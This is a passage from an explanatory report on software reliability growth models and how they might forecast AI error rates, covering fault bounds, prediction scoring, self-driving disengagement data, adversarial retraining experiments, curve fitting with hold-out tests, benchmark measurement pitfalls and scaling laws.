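The bound can be far above the true rate, as it is for most of the life of the 112-fault machine.

| Hours run | Expected failures per 1,000 hours | Upper bound for 112 faults |
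|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10.7 | 412 |
| 1,000 | 4.7 | 41 |
| 10,000 | 0.91 | 4.1 |
| 100,000 | 0.37 | 0.41 |

By hour 100,000 the two figures are nearly equal, because each of the hundred rare faults causes a failure every 100,000 hours, the worst rate for that exposure. No formula based only on N and t could guarantee a lower rate.

The bound applies to an average, so a particular program's failure rate can exceed it. If all 1,000 faults in the example have the worst possible rate, about 368 will survive the million demands, with a standard deviation of 15. The actual failure rate will therefore rarely be more than a tenth above the bound. But if the program has a single such fault, the fault has a 37% chance of surviving, and the failure rate is then e times the bound.

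Knowing how widely the failure rates are spread makes the limit tighter. If they follow a log-normal distribution, the number of faults per unit of ln φ can nowhere exceed N/(σ√(2π)), the height of the bell curve's peak. Adding up φe^(−φt) across all values of ln φ gives 1/t, so the failure intensity is at most

N / (σ√(2π)·t)

For σ = 3, the limit in the example drops from 3.7 to 1.3 failures per 10,000 demands. This version helps only if σ is above about 1.08, which it was in all the IBM and Stratus products.

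The bound assumes that engineers detect each fault and remove it the first time it causes a failure. If a fault has to cause d failures before they remove it, the bound becomes Nd/(e·t). With d = 10, the bound in the example rises from 3.7 to 37 failures per 10,000 demands. If nobody repairs the faults, the bound no longer limits the failure rate, since a fault that causes a failure every 100 demands will keep doing so. The derivation also assumes that a repair leaves the other faults' failure rates unchanged, that the operational profile stays the same, and that the program's failure rate is the sum of the rates of its faults.

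Engineers usually estimate N, the number of faults, from the size of the program, since it grows roughly in proportion to the number of lines of code. An estimate that is twice too high only doubles the bound, which is a much smaller error than choosing the wrong growth curve. High reliability still requires long testing. In the worst case, a program with ten faults needs about 37 years of testing and repair before it has a 90% chance of running for a year without failure.

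### How well the models predict

By the mid-1980s engineers had many models and no agreed way to choose among them. Abdel-ghaly, Chan and Littlewood (1986), in *Evaluation of competing software reliability predictions*, observed that different models could give very different results for the same program. They tested the models by sequential forecasting. After each failure, a model uses only the record so far to predict when the next failure will occur, and the analyst compares that prediction with the actual time.

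Bev Littlewood, who worked on these methods with colleagues into the 1990s, describes two ways to score such forecasts in *Comparing reliability predictions with reality* (Littlewood, 2025), a message to a system safety mailing list. One of them, the u-plot, checks a single model. If the model gives a 30% chance that the next failure will come within five hours, and the failure comes at exactly five hours, the forecast scores 0.3. Over many failures, an accurate model's scores spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the model is too optimistic, failures come earlier than predicted and the scores bunch near 0. The analyst can measure this bunching and use it to correct the model's next forecasts, which Littlewood calls recalibration.

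Prequential likelihood compares two models by multiplying together, for each one, the probability densities it gave in advance to the times at which failures occurred. Suppose one model predicts that the next failure will come after 10 hours on average and another predicts 20, both with exponentially distributed waiting times. If the failure comes after 5 hours, the first model's density is about 1.6 times the second's. One such result is weak evidence, but after ten the ratio of the products would be about 84 to 1.

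No model performed best in all of these comparisons. Abdel-ghaly and colleagues therefore stopped looking for one that was best in general and gave users a way to choose the most suitable model for each program. Their method works only after a program has failed often enough for users to score the candidate models, and it doesn't show whether a model that predicted the next failure well will also predict the failure rate several years ahead.

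In the largest recent comparison, *Applicability of Software Reliability Growth Models to Open Source Software*, Mičko, Chren and Rossi collected 383,788 defect reports from 88 software projects on GitHub and fitted nine models to each project. They measured fit by R², the share of the variation in the cumulative number of defects that the curve explains. Average R² ranged from 0.979 for the log-logistic model, an S-shaped curve with a long tail, to 0.896 for the S-shaped model described above. Goel-Okumoto scored 0.935, Musa-Okumoto 0.931 and Duane's power law 0.963.

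These scores are less impressive than they sound, because a cumulative count can only rise and almost any rising curve will follow it closely. A straight line fitted to a count that grows as the square root of time has an R² of 0.96, even though the line implies a steady failure rate and the real rate is falling throughout. In Lyu's example, Goel-Okumoto and Musa-Okumoto both score at least 0.96 on the eight-hourly totals, but their predictions for the distant future differ by a factor of more than 100,000. The four models with the highest averages on GitHub also have at least three adjustable constants each, while Goel-Okumoto, Musa-Okumoto and Duane have two.

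The ranking was also unstable. When the researchers divided the projects into small, medium and large by number of faults, the models' positions agreed across the three groups only 3.7% of the time. They found no significant difference between the nine models on the Akaike information criterion, a score that penalises extra constants. They acknowledge that a model can fit well and predict badly, and cite an earlier study of five open-source projects in which the Weibull model, a more flexible version of Goel-Okumoto, fit best but predicted worst.

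Using calendar dates may also make predictions less accurate, because dates don't reflect how heavily people use a program. Public bug trackers rarely record execution time, the time a processor spends running the program, although according to Lyu, predictions improved when Musa proposed in 1975 that engineers measure it.

Even studies that hold back data often hold back very little. In *Software Reliability Models with Bathtub-shaped Fault Detection*, Nafreen and Fiondella used data from 19 weeks of testing, during which testers found 328 faults in a program of 1.3 million lines. They fitted their models to the first 17 weeks and then predicted the last two. The model that scored best on the Akaike criterion was not the one that predicted those two weeks best. They also complain that some researchers wrongly claim to have tested prediction.

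Derek Jones wrote to the safety mailing list in February 2025 that he had found no paper comparing the predicted time to the next fault with the actual time. Littlewood replied that he had published methods for doing so about forty years earlier. In his view, the many new models since then had brought "only very minor benefits in model accuracy", and checking several existing ones would often do as well. Both agreed that too few failure records had been published. Two months earlier, The Shape of Code had also found too little data to be confident that one model consistently predicts better than the rest.

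## What counts as time, failure and repair in an AI system?

Reliability growth models assume that testers run a system, see it fail and repair the fault responsible. An analyst who applies these models to AI has to decide what counts as running, failing and repairing. A programmer usually fixes a fault by changing a few lines of code, but retraining an AI model can change all of its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output, and engineers can rarely trace a false answer to any one weight.

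Pan and colleagues suggest that repair can mean retraining the model, revising its policies or tightening the checks on its actions, and that exposure can be measured in miles, hours of work on tasks or calls to software tools.

### When an output counts as a failure

A translation can be partly right, which makes its failure harder to define than a program crash. Bastani and Chen (1990) argued in *Assessment of the reliability of AI programs* that reliability models for AI must allow for outputs that are hard to classify as correct or incorrect. In *On the Reliability of AI Planning Software in Real-Time Applications*, Chen, Bastani and Tsao (1995) had experts grade each output from 0 (acceptable) to 1 (a definite failure). The system fails once the total of its grades exceeds a set limit.

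One example is a program that plans missions for a combat aircraft. Suppose each plan carries a 0.1 probability of detection by radar, and the system fails when the sum of these probabilities exceeds 1. It then fails on the eleventh mission. An analyst who counted every imperfect plan as a failure would record eleven failures instead of one.

Pan and colleagues count a correct answer as a failure if the reasoning behind it was invalid, and count abstention as a success if the system lacked support for an answer. The second rule makes sense for safety but complicates an error history. Suppose a system answers 100 questions and gets 20 wrong. Its successor abstains on 15 of those 20 and on 10 that the old version got right. Failures drop from 20 to 5, but correct answers also drop, from 80 to 70.

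The kinds of failure users report also change as a product matures. In the older version of Qwen, a family of open models from Alibaba, crashes made up 146 of 245 reported problems, according to *Why Does the LLM Stop Computing*. In newer models, the reports shifted towards wrong behaviour. A curve fitted to all reports together would mix a falling crash rate with a rate of wrong answers that might not be falling.

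### Four possible time axes

In a weapons test, running time is the denominator of the failure rate, and it also exposes the faults that engineers go on to repair. A chatbot with fixed weights, however, can answer a billion questions without improving, because nothing changes until its developers release another version. The number of questions is the right denominator for its failure rate, but it predicts improvement only if developers use the failures to train the next version.

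| Axis | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Date | Available for almost every published result | Research effort varies from year to year |
| Computing power used in training | Measures a major input to improvement | Leaves out better algorithms and data |
| Amount of training data | Has a known relationship with error in some tasks | Leaves out the data's quality and relevance |
| Number of uses | Gives a true failure rate | Causes no improvement unless failures lead to repairs |

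Hong, Lian and colleagues recommend counting calls to an algorithm, or miles for a car, instead of calendar time. *Bridging the Data Gap in AI Reliability Research and Establishing DR-AIR* goes further for generative AI: it considers time less meaningful and suggests measuring the overall error rate. Because that rate describes a single version, a forecast still needs a variable against which to track improvement across versions.

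The shape of an error curve can depend on whether it is plotted against training data or calendar time. In experiments by Hestness and colleagues, speech recognition error fell as a power law in training data, with an exponent of about 0.30. If developers double their data every year, error falls by a steady 19% a year, and a fiftyfold reduction takes about 19 years. If they instead add the same amount of data every year, error also falls as a power law in time, and a fiftyfold reduction from its level at the end of the first year takes about 460,000 years. The forecast therefore depends on how quickly the data grows.

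Some error rates may fall along an axis such as model size while others barely change. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) tested how often language models hallucinate when asked for code that cannot exist. For theoretical impossibilities, the rate was 84% among models with up to 7 billion parameters and 32% among those with at least 80 billion. But in one pair of models, the larger hallucinated on 80% of prompts about plausible things that do not exist, and the smaller on 79%. These figures compare different models rather than tracking one model under repair, but they show that a single error rate can hide kinds of failure that respond very differently to the same change.

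The unit of exposure also matters. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) studied long answers from Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. The larger models' answers started out more accurate, but their accuracy tended to fall faster as the answer went on. Scoring only the first claim in each answer could therefore show more improvement than scoring the whole answer.

Some failure records contain no data on exposure. The AI Incident Database had collected 878 reports of harm or near-harm when *Bridging the Data Gap* described it. Nobody knows how many systems were in use or how many incidents went unreported, so the reports can help explain why systems fail but can't be used to estimate how often they do.

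### Retraining as repair

A new version of an AI model can lose abilities that the old one had. Pan and colleagues raise this risk for systems that update themselves, and advise engineers to treat every update as a repair that needs new testing. Software reliability models for imperfect debugging allow a repair to introduce a fault, but they still follow one fault at a time, whereas retraining may correct many answers and break many others at once.

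Suppose a model gets 100 questions wrong on a test of 1,000, and a retrained version gets 80 wrong. The new version may have corrected 20 answers and broken none, or it may have corrected 60 and broken 40 that used to be right. If each further retraining corrects the same proportion of wrong answers and breaks the same proportion of right ones, the error rate after ten retrainings in total will be about 1.1% in the first case and 6.9% in the second. Both cases produce the same published error rates, 10% and then 8%, so they can be told apart only by comparing the individual answers.

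The worst-case bound of Bishop and Bloomfield is also not guaranteed to hold under retraining, because it requires that repairing one fault leaves the failure rates of the others unchanged, and retraining may change them.

Frequent updates cause a related problem for models that assume a fixed number of faults. Yim (2025), in *Evaluation of a Foundational Model and Stochastic Models*, examined seven years of outages at machine learning services with billions of users. Developers may update such software daily or weekly, adding some faults and removing others, so the total keeps changing. Yim therefore forecast the monthly number of outages directly. Over six years, the average error of a large pretrained forecasting model was only 1.3% smaller than that of a simple average of the previous six months, and in the last two of those years simple averages did better.

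Yim's case against growth models depends mainly on the argument that faults change, because the curve fitting tested general probability distributions, not the Goel-Okumoto or Musa-Okumoto curves. Outages are also a poor guide to accuracy, since Yim attributed only 2.9% of those in the last three years to machine learning itself.

### Self-driving cars, the closest precedent

California requires companies that test self-driving cars on its roads to report both disengagements and miles driven. The miles measure exposure, which most records of AI failures lack. *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data* (Hong, Min and colleagues, 2021) analysed the reports of four companies from December 2017 to November 2019. Every car had a test driver who could take control.

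Their model uses miles driven to measure exposure and calendar time to track improvement. A car's expected number of disengagements on a given day is the miles it drives that day multiplied by a baseline rate per mile, which changes with the date. The same approach would suit a language model, with questions replacing miles.

| Company | Thousands of miles | Disengagements | Average per 1,000 miles | Fitted rate at the start | Fitted rate at the end |
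|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 2,710 | 224 | 0.083 | about 0.1 | about 0.05 |
| Cruise | 1,279 | 154 | 0.120 | about 0.2 | about 0.05 |
| Pony AI | 191 | 43 | 0.225 | about 10 | about 0.1 |
| Zoox | 98 | 58 | 0.593 | about 0.6 | about 0.6 |

Hong, Min and colleagues fitted three standard software curves, Musa-Okumoto, Weibull and Gompertz. The Gompertz curve is S-shaped and can rise before it falls. They also fitted a spline, a flexible curve made of smoothly joined pieces. The next table shows how far each model's Akaike score was above the best score for that company. The best model has a value of zero, and differences of less than about 2 mean little.

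| Company | Musa-Okumoto | Gompertz | Weibull | Spline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 13.6 | 13.5 | 14.4 | 0 |
| Cruise | 5.2 | 1.3 | 2.2 | 0 |
| Pony AI | 20.1 | 24.8 | 19.0 | 0 |
| Zoox | 0 | 1.9 | 1.7 | 1.1 |

The three standard curves fit the Waymo data almost equally well, even with 224 events and 2.7 million miles. The spline fits Waymo and Pony AI much better because it can follow ups and downs within the two years. That flexibility does not help with forecasting, because the pieces of a spline give no information about what happens after the last month of data.

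All the standard curves stayed within the 95% confidence band around the spline for Waymo, Cruise and Zoox, but none described Pony AI's events adequately. During the first 200 days, all of Pony AI's disengagements came from two cars that each drove about 10 miles a day. The starting rate of 10 disengagements per 1,000 miles, and so the apparent hundredfold improvement, depends on those two cars.

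Waymo's improvement is also uneven. With the published parameters, its Gompertz curve rises from 0.076 disengagements per 1,000 miles to 0.094 after eight months, then falls to 0.056 by the end.

### How Waymo's trend disappeared

In 2026, Pan and colleagues reanalysed the same 479 disengagements. They added up each company's disengagements and miles by month and assumed that the rate per mile changes by a constant factor each month. A factor of 0.93, for example, means the rate falls 7% a month. The last column below shows the total change their estimates imply from the first month to the last.

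| Company | Monthly factor | Variation compared with the Poisson model | Final rate as a share of the first (95% range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 0.979 | 2.03 times | 61% (30–130%) |
| Cruise | 0.930 | 1.09 times | 19% (11–33%) |
| Pony AI | 0.864 | 2.99 times | 3% (0.5–23%) |
| Zoox | 1.008 | 1.12 times | 120% (40–340%) |

In a Poisson model, the variance of a count equals its expected value, but the variance of Waymo's monthly counts was about twice that. Pan and colleagues therefore multiplied the standard error of Waymo's trend by the square root of 2.03, or about 1.42.

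The correction changes only the uncertainty of the estimated trend. Waymo's estimate is still a fall of 0.021 per month in the logarithm of the rate, but its standard error grows from 0.011 to 0.016. If Waymo's cars were not improving, a trend at least this far from zero would occur about 6% of the time under the Poisson model and 19% of the time after the correction, so the evidence of improvement was weak even before the correction. The corrected range still includes a 70% fall, so the analysis does not show that Waymo failed to improve.

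Pan and colleagues suggest that the extra variation could come from clusters of bad months, changes in the fleet or a different mix of routes. Hong, Min and colleagues had found almost no difference between cars in how prone they were to disengagement, so changes from month to month are the likelier explanation. Benchmark scores for speech or translation could vary in a similar way, because a change of test set or scoring method affects every answer at once.

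Neither study held back later months of data to test a forecast, and their curves soon diverge. Over the two years after the data end, Waymo's Gompertz curve falls by another 80%, while the curve with a constant monthly factor falls by 40%.

Disengagements are also a rough measure of failure. A cautious driver may take over when the car would have coped, and a dangerous manoeuvre goes unrecorded if the driver does nothing. The reports that Hong, Min and colleagues used omitted speed and street type, so a company could lower its rate by choosing easier roads. Users probably find factual errors harder to catch, since people have less reason to ask a question when they already know the answer. User reports would then miss many false answers, and the share they miss could grow as the answers become more plausible.

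### A declining process and a constant one

Bastani and Chen proposed in 1990 that AI programs fail because of bugs, which programmers can remove, and because of what they called intrinsic faults, which are limits of the program's basic method. A route planner that takes shortcuts in its calculations to save time will sometimes choose a poor route even if its code has no bugs.

They modified the Musa-Okumoto model to include both. In the fuller 1995 version by Chen and colleagues, exposure is the number of requests, n, and the probability of failure on the next request is approximately

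λ₀ / (1 + λ₀θn) + c

The first term is the Musa-Okumoto decline in failure rate as programmers remove bugs. The constant c covers intrinsic faults. Chen and colleagues divide c into poor solutions and missed deadlines, because a faster computer reduces missed deadlines without improving the method.

Suppose bugs cause a failure on 10% of requests at first, θ is 0.05, and intrinsic faults cause a failure on another 2%.

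| Requests tested | Failures from bugs | Failures from intrinsic faults | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 2% | 12% |
| 100 | 6.7% | 2% | 8.7% |
| 1,000 | 1.7% | 2% | 3.7% |
| 10,000 | 0.2% | 2% | 2.2% |

After 10,000 requests, the program has a 33% chance of handling the next 50 without a failure. Removing every remaining bug would raise that only to 36%, so the programmers would do better to change the method.

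Chen and colleagues estimate the two terms separately, which requires testers to classify each failure. In their example, poor solutions appear on the 2nd, 8th and 25th missions, so the estimated rate of such failures is 3 in 25 missions. This classification works when a programmer can find the bug behind a failure. When a language model gives a false answer, usually nobody can tell whether more training would correct it or whether the method makes it unavoidable. An analyst then has to infer the constant from the shape of the total, which looks much like a pure decline until the bug term is small. In the table, the constant accounts for only a sixth of the failures at the start.

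Hong, Lian and colleagues also doubt that engineers can remove every AI error. They add that AI depends more on its operating conditions than ordinary software does. For example, a system may fail to recognise an object missing from its training data, and testing on familiar objects will not expose that fault. Their argument makes a constant term plausible, but they do not estimate its size.

The constant c is also specific to a method. When developers replace the method, c can fall, and the error rate then declines again where the model predicted it would stay level. Bastani and Chen allowed for another source of growth, a knowledge base that expands over time. New training data plays a similar role in a modern language model and may correct errors that looked intrinsic in the previous version.

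### An image classifier under attack

The self-driving records don't show what the companies repaired or when. An experiment in *Quantitative assessment of machine learning reliability and resilience* (Faddi, da Mata and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to the cycle of failure and repair that growth models describe. *Bridging the Data Gap* explains the procedure.

1. The researchers trained an image classifier on 50,000 small pictures in ten categories until it reached a set accuracy, such as 70%.
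2. They altered pictures from a separate set of 10,000, using two methods of adding noise designed to fool the classifier.
3. They tested the classifier on a mixture of clean and altered pictures and counted its mistakes.
4. They retrained it on the mixture and repeated the process, for about 30 rounds.

Here a failure is a misclassified picture, exposure is the number of pictures, and repair is retraining. The researchers fitted software reliability growth models to the number of mistakes in each round. Some models included covariates, which are measured conditions such as the strength of the noise, the mix of attacks and the learning rate (how strongly each retraining step changes the classifier). The models with covariates described the mistakes more accurately.

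For example, suppose a classifier has 1,000 undiscovered failures, and a standard attack finds 10% of the remaining ones in each round. The first round finds 100. If the second round uses an attack equivalent to two standard ones, it finds 19% of the remaining 900, or 171. An analyst who ignored the stronger attack would conclude that the classifier had become worse.

To test question answering, an analyst likewise needs either a fixed set of questions or a record of how their difficulty changed.

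The model assumes a finite stock of failures, and the experiment gives less support to that assumption. Retraining produces a different classifier, and new noise can make it misclassify pictures that the old one recognised. Accuracy did not always improve from round to round. Faddi and colleagues used a separate model to track how it fell and recovered, because a growth curve alone cannot represent such a fall. The failures also came from deliberate attacks, and every picture had a definite right answer, so the rate at which ordinary factual mistakes disappear cannot be inferred from how fast these failures declined.

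Published histories of factual error fit this cycle even less well. They usually list the best score any laboratory had achieved by each date, so successive points may come from unrelated systems, and the "repair" between them is the work of a whole research field. Such a record cannot get worse, because it leaves out any system that scores below the best one. A hospital's error rate, however, may rise when it updates its transcription software, even in a year when the best published score improves.

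## How can an error history be fitted and the forecast tested?

A published history of AI accuracy lists dates and percentages, whereas most reliability growth models use the times at which a single system failed. An analyst can treat the error percentage on each date as an estimate of failure intensity, measured in failures per item. For example, a speech recogniser that gets 50 of 1,000 words wrong has an estimated failure intensity of 0.05 per word on its release date.

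Reliability engineers do something similar for systems that are used once and either work or fail. In an example from Reliawiki's *Mixed Data*, such a system fails 20 times in 50 trials. Crow's model estimates a 27% chance of failure at the end of the test, with a 90% range of 18% to 60%. It predicts about six more failures in the next 25 trials, whereas the average failure rate over the first 50 would give ten. The number of trials is also the time axis here, but a history of AI benchmark results has to use release dates.

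The fits to speech recognition, machine translation and question answering follow the same steps:

1. Collect dated results on one test with one scoring method.
2. Fit several curves to the earlier results.
3. Use each curve to forecast the later results.
4. Compare its misses with those of a naive rule, such as "no change".

### The candidate curves

In these formulas, E is the error rate and t is the number of years since a chosen start date.

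| Curve | Formula | How the error rate falls | Closest reliability model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | E = a − bt | By the same number of percentage points each year | None |
| Exponential | E = A·e^(−kt) | By the same share each year | Goel-Okumoto |
| Power law | E = A·t^(−α) | By the same share each time t doubles | Duane and Crow |
| Exponential plus floor | E = c + A·e^(−kt) | Towards c, quickly | Goel-Okumoto with a constant added |
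| Power law plus floor | E = c + A·t^(−α) | Towards c, slowly | Bastani and Chen's two streams of failures |

Least-squares regression fits the straight line directly, by making the sum of the squared misses as small as possible. Taking logarithms turns the exponential and the power law into straight lines too:

ln E = ln A − kt

ln E = ln A − α ln t

On this scale, forecasting 2% when the true rate is 1% is as large a miss as forecasting 20% when the true rate is 10%. The scale suits forecasts of when a system will reach a deployment threshold, because those depend on how many times the error rate must halve.

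Take an invented series of five results:

| Year (t) | Error rate | ln t | ln E, with E in per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 0 | 2.996 |
| 2 | 15% | 0.693 | 2.708 |
| 3 | 12% | 1.099 | 2.485 |
| 4 | 9% | 1.386 | 2.197 |
| 5 | 8% | 1.609 | 2.079 |

For the exponential, the average of t is 3 and the average of ln E is 2.493. The slope of the regression line is the sum of (t − 3) × ln E divided by the sum of (t − 3)². The first sum is −2.34 and the second is 10, so the slope is −0.234. This means k is 0.234 and the error rate falls by about 21% a year. The line passes through the point where t and ln E are at their averages, so ln A is 2.493 + 3 × 0.234, or about 3.196, and A is about 24.4%.

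Fitting the power law uses the same calculation with ln t in place of t. The two sums are −0.936 and 1.615, so α is 0.58, and A is 21.1%.

Taking logarithms does not straighten a curve with a floor, so the analyst picks a trial value of the floor, c, subtracts it from every error rate and fits the remainder as before. The analyst repeats this for other values and keeps the c whose complete curve comes closest to the data. The best whole-percentage floor for the exponential is 5%. The power law fits best with a floor of zero, which is the same as having no floor.

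Now suppose two later error rates are 7% in year 6 and 6% in year 8. The typical miss in the next table is the root-mean-square difference between the logarithms of the forecast and observed error rates, which is roughly the miss as a percentage of the error rate.

| Method | Typical miss in years 1–5 | Forecast for year 6 | Forecast for year 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 9.4% | 3.8% | −2.2% |
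| Exponential | 4.1% | 6.0% | 3.7% |
| Power law | 5.6% | 7.5% | 6.3% |
| Exponential plus 5% floor | 2.4% | 6.9% | 5.8% |
| No change after year 5 | – | 8.0% | 8.0% |
| Actual result | – | 7.0% | 6.0% |

The straight line reaches zero early in year 8 and then predicts a negative error rate, so it is useless for long-range forecasts. The power law and the exponential with a floor give similar forecasts for year 8, but the exponential never falls below 5%, while the power law reaches 1% in year 193.

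### Testing a curve on results it has not seen

The last two columns of the table show a hold-out forecast. The plain exponential fits the first five results better than the power law, but its forecasts are worse. By year 8, its forecast is further from the true value than one that assumes progress had stopped.

The same thing happens with real data, including data from outside software. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested six formulas on the costs of 62 technologies. For each past year, they fitted the formulas to the costs known by then and forecast the later ones. A formula that combined time with cumulative production matched past costs well but made large and inconsistent forecasting errors, so they removed it from their main comparison.

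Adding a constant to a curve can't worsen its best fit to past data. For example, a plain exponential is the same as an exponential with a floor of zero, so choosing the best floor can't fit worse than having none. With enough constants, a curve can pass through every point, as the textbook chapter *Evaluating forecast accuracy* warns. *Evaluating Forecasting Methods* (2012) advises against choosing between models by how well they fit past data, and against using R².

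A better test compares a curve's forecast errors with those of a naive forecast that repeats the last value. *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy* includes measures of this kind. A ratio above 1 means the curve did worse than assuming no progress. In the invented series, the exponential's average forecast error, measured in logarithms, is 1.5 times that of the naive forecast, while the power law's is 0.27 times.

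A forecast of no change is easy to beat while error rates are falling steadily. A harder baseline to beat starts from the latest result and continues the average past rate of change. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) tested this method on the costs of 53 technologies and found it more accurate on average than regression on time, especially over short periods. In the invented series, the error rate fell by an average of 20.5% a year, so the method forecasts 6.4% for year 6 and 4.0% for year 8.

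The method also gives a margin of error. The yearly changes in ln E have a standard deviation of 0.080. A three-year forecast is uncertain because three new changes will occur and because the average change is estimated from only four past ones. The standard error is therefore 0.080 × √(3 + 9/4), or 0.18. The 95% range for year 8 is 2.2% to 7.2%, which includes every curve's forecast except the straight line's. The calculation assumes that each year's deviation from the trend is independent of the last. Farmer and Lafond found signs that deviations persist, which would widen the range.

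A hold-out test is only fair if the later results play no part in the forecast. The lecture notes *Forecasting and Model Evaluation* repeat the statistician Chris Chatfield's list of ways to cheat. One is to try several curves, keep the one that best matches the held-out results, and report that match as its accuracy. Another is to use later values of an explanatory variable, such as the computing power that developers actually bought in 2025 in a forecast supposedly made from 2022.

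Without a hold-out test, the same data can support very different forecasts. METR, which evaluates AI models, measures the length of task that a model can complete with 50% success, where length is the time the task takes a human. It fitted an exponential curve in which this length doubles every seven months. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted an S-shaped curve to 15 of the same models and found a mean squared error of 27, against 340 for METR's exponential. On their curve, growth had already begun to slow in June 2025.

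That comparison favours the S-shaped curve, because Ge and colleagues chose its constants to minimise this same error, whereas METR fitted its trend to logarithms. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the two are not directly comparable and present the curve as evidence that such forecasts are fragile. Progress did not level off in 2026, and by December the leading models often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

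### How an error history can mislead

Sampling error matters most when systems are good, because they make few mistakes on a test. If a system gets 2% of 1,000 items wrong, the standard error is √(0.02 × 0.98/1,000), or 0.44 percentage points. The 95% margin is 1.96 times that, or 0.87 points, so the true rate is probably between 1.1% and 2.9% (1.2% to 3.1% by an exact calculation). If the next system scores 1.5% on another 1,000 items, the improvement of 0.5 points is smaller than its standard error of 0.59 points.

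On a logarithmic scale, the standard error of a measured error rate is about one divided by the square root of the number of mistakes, or 7% for a system with 200 mistakes and 22% for one with 20. The latest results influence a forecast most, but they are the least certain because they contain the fewest mistakes. If the test sizes are known, an analyst can correct for this by weighting each result by its number of mistakes.

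Items are often related, for example when several questions concern the same passage. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) found that accounting for this can more than triple the standard error. Tripling it would widen the margin around the 2% rate to 2.6 points, larger than the rate itself. *evalci* (2026), which presents software for these calculations, reanalysed a public comparison of several models and found that a third of the gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not statistically significant.

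A list of record results can only improve over time, so this noise looks like progress. Suppose ten laboratories each have a system with a true error rate of 5% and test it on their own random sample of 1,000 items. The best of the ten will score 3.9% on average. With a hundred laboratories, the best will average 3.3%, a third below the true rate, even though no system has improved. The effect is smaller when all the systems take the same test, since they tend to get the same hard items wrong.

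Companies can also select results before publishing them. Chatbot Arena, a site that ranks chatbots by users' votes, let some companies test several versions privately and publish only the score of the one they preferred. In simulations, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points on the site's rating scale. Some forecasters deliberately use only record results, which makes sense for predicting what the best system will achieve. For example, *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) fits S-shaped curves to record benchmark scores.

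Training on the test has a similar effect. If a model has memorised the answers to 30% of the items and gets 10% of the others wrong, its measured error rate is 7%. Developers who repeatedly tune a system to one test also lower its measured error more than its true error. As copies of a test spread online, models can memorise more of the answers each year, which can look like steady improvement.

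Changing the test or scoring method can raise or lower the measured error rate even if a system's knowledge stays the same. Suppose a system knows 80% of the answers and guesses the rest. Its error rate is 15% if each question has four choices and 18% if it has ten. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, compared two research teams' results on the same test of common sense. One team's models improved smoothly, while the other's alternately improved and worsened. The teams had used different numbers of answer choices, among other differences. After such a change, the analyst should start a new series or rescore the old systems.

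A power law's forecast also depends on its assumed start date, as the first section showed, and a closer fit is a poor basis for choosing it. If the invented project began five years earlier, its five results would fall in years 6 to 10, and the exponent would rise from 0.58 to 1.84. The typical miss on the first five results would drop from 5.6% to 2.7%, but the forecast for the last result would fall from 6.3% to 4.8%, further from the true 6%. The start date acts as a hidden extra constant, so an analyst should fix it in advance and report how much the forecast depends on it.

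### Scaling laws, machine learning's own growth curves

Neural scaling laws are machine learning's equivalent of growth curves, with training data, model size or computing power in place of time. In 2017, Hestness and colleagues described three stages of learning as training data increases. With very little data, a model does no better than guessing. Its error then falls as a power law, and finally levels off at an irreducible error, which may come from mislabelled examples or from a task that is partly unpredictable. Hestness and colleagues had seen this last stage only in toy problems.

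Individual models did, however, level off. A speech recogniser with 1.7 million parameters stopped improving after about 170 hours of training audio, and one with 6 million after about 860 hours. A larger model could go below the floor that a smaller one reached.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 language models and fitted

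L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and L is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token. E here is the irreducible loss, not an error rate. It exists because even a perfect model couldn't know which word a writer will choose next. A factual question usually has a right answer, so a floor in loss does not imply a floor in factual error.

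The constant is also hard to measure. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed most of the data from a published graph and refitted the formula. The estimated irreducible loss rose from 1.69 to 1.82, because the original fitting program had stopped too early. For Chinchilla, the 70-billion-parameter model that Hoffmann and colleagues trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, this reduces the remaining room for improvement, which is the loss above the constant, from 0.23 to 0.16. Halving that excess takes about 88 times as much computing power under the original fit and 49 times as much under the new one, if the computing power is divided optimally between model size and data.

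The original fit also gave a range of 0.454 to 0.455 for the exponent that sets the best model size. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that such precision would require about 600,000 training runs.

More careful experiments have not solved the problem of estimating the constant, irreducible loss. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, found that scaling laws hold even for models with 4 million parameters, but only after a thorough search for the best training settings. They saw no law when they tried four combinations of settings for each model size, but with 256, a law fitted to models of up to 34 million parameters accurately predicted the loss of models with 268 million. Yet the estimates of irreducible loss varied widely when they repeated the fit on different samples of 128 runs per size. They consider such estimates unreliable until the curve has begun to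 flatten.

This uncertainty can change a practical decision. The same researchers compared two language model designs that differ in where they place a step called normalisation. The fitted curves showed one design eventually overtaking the other if each had its own irreducible loss, but not if both shared the same one.

### Do scaling laws predict task accuracy?

Lower loss doesn't guarantee more correct answers. Lourie and colleagues (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that accuracy followed loss smoothly and predictably in only 18 (39%). In the others, accuracy was noisy, jumped suddenly, showed no trend or got worse.

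Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, had more success by leaving loss out and predicting accuracy directly from computing power. If Q is accuracy and C is the computing power used in training, their formula is

−ln Q = A/C^α

When accuracy (Q) is high, −ln Q is almost equal to the error rate. At 95% accuracy, for example, −ln Q is 0.051 and the error rate is 0.05. The formula is then nearly a power law for error with no floor, though there is also a version for tests with mislabelled answers.

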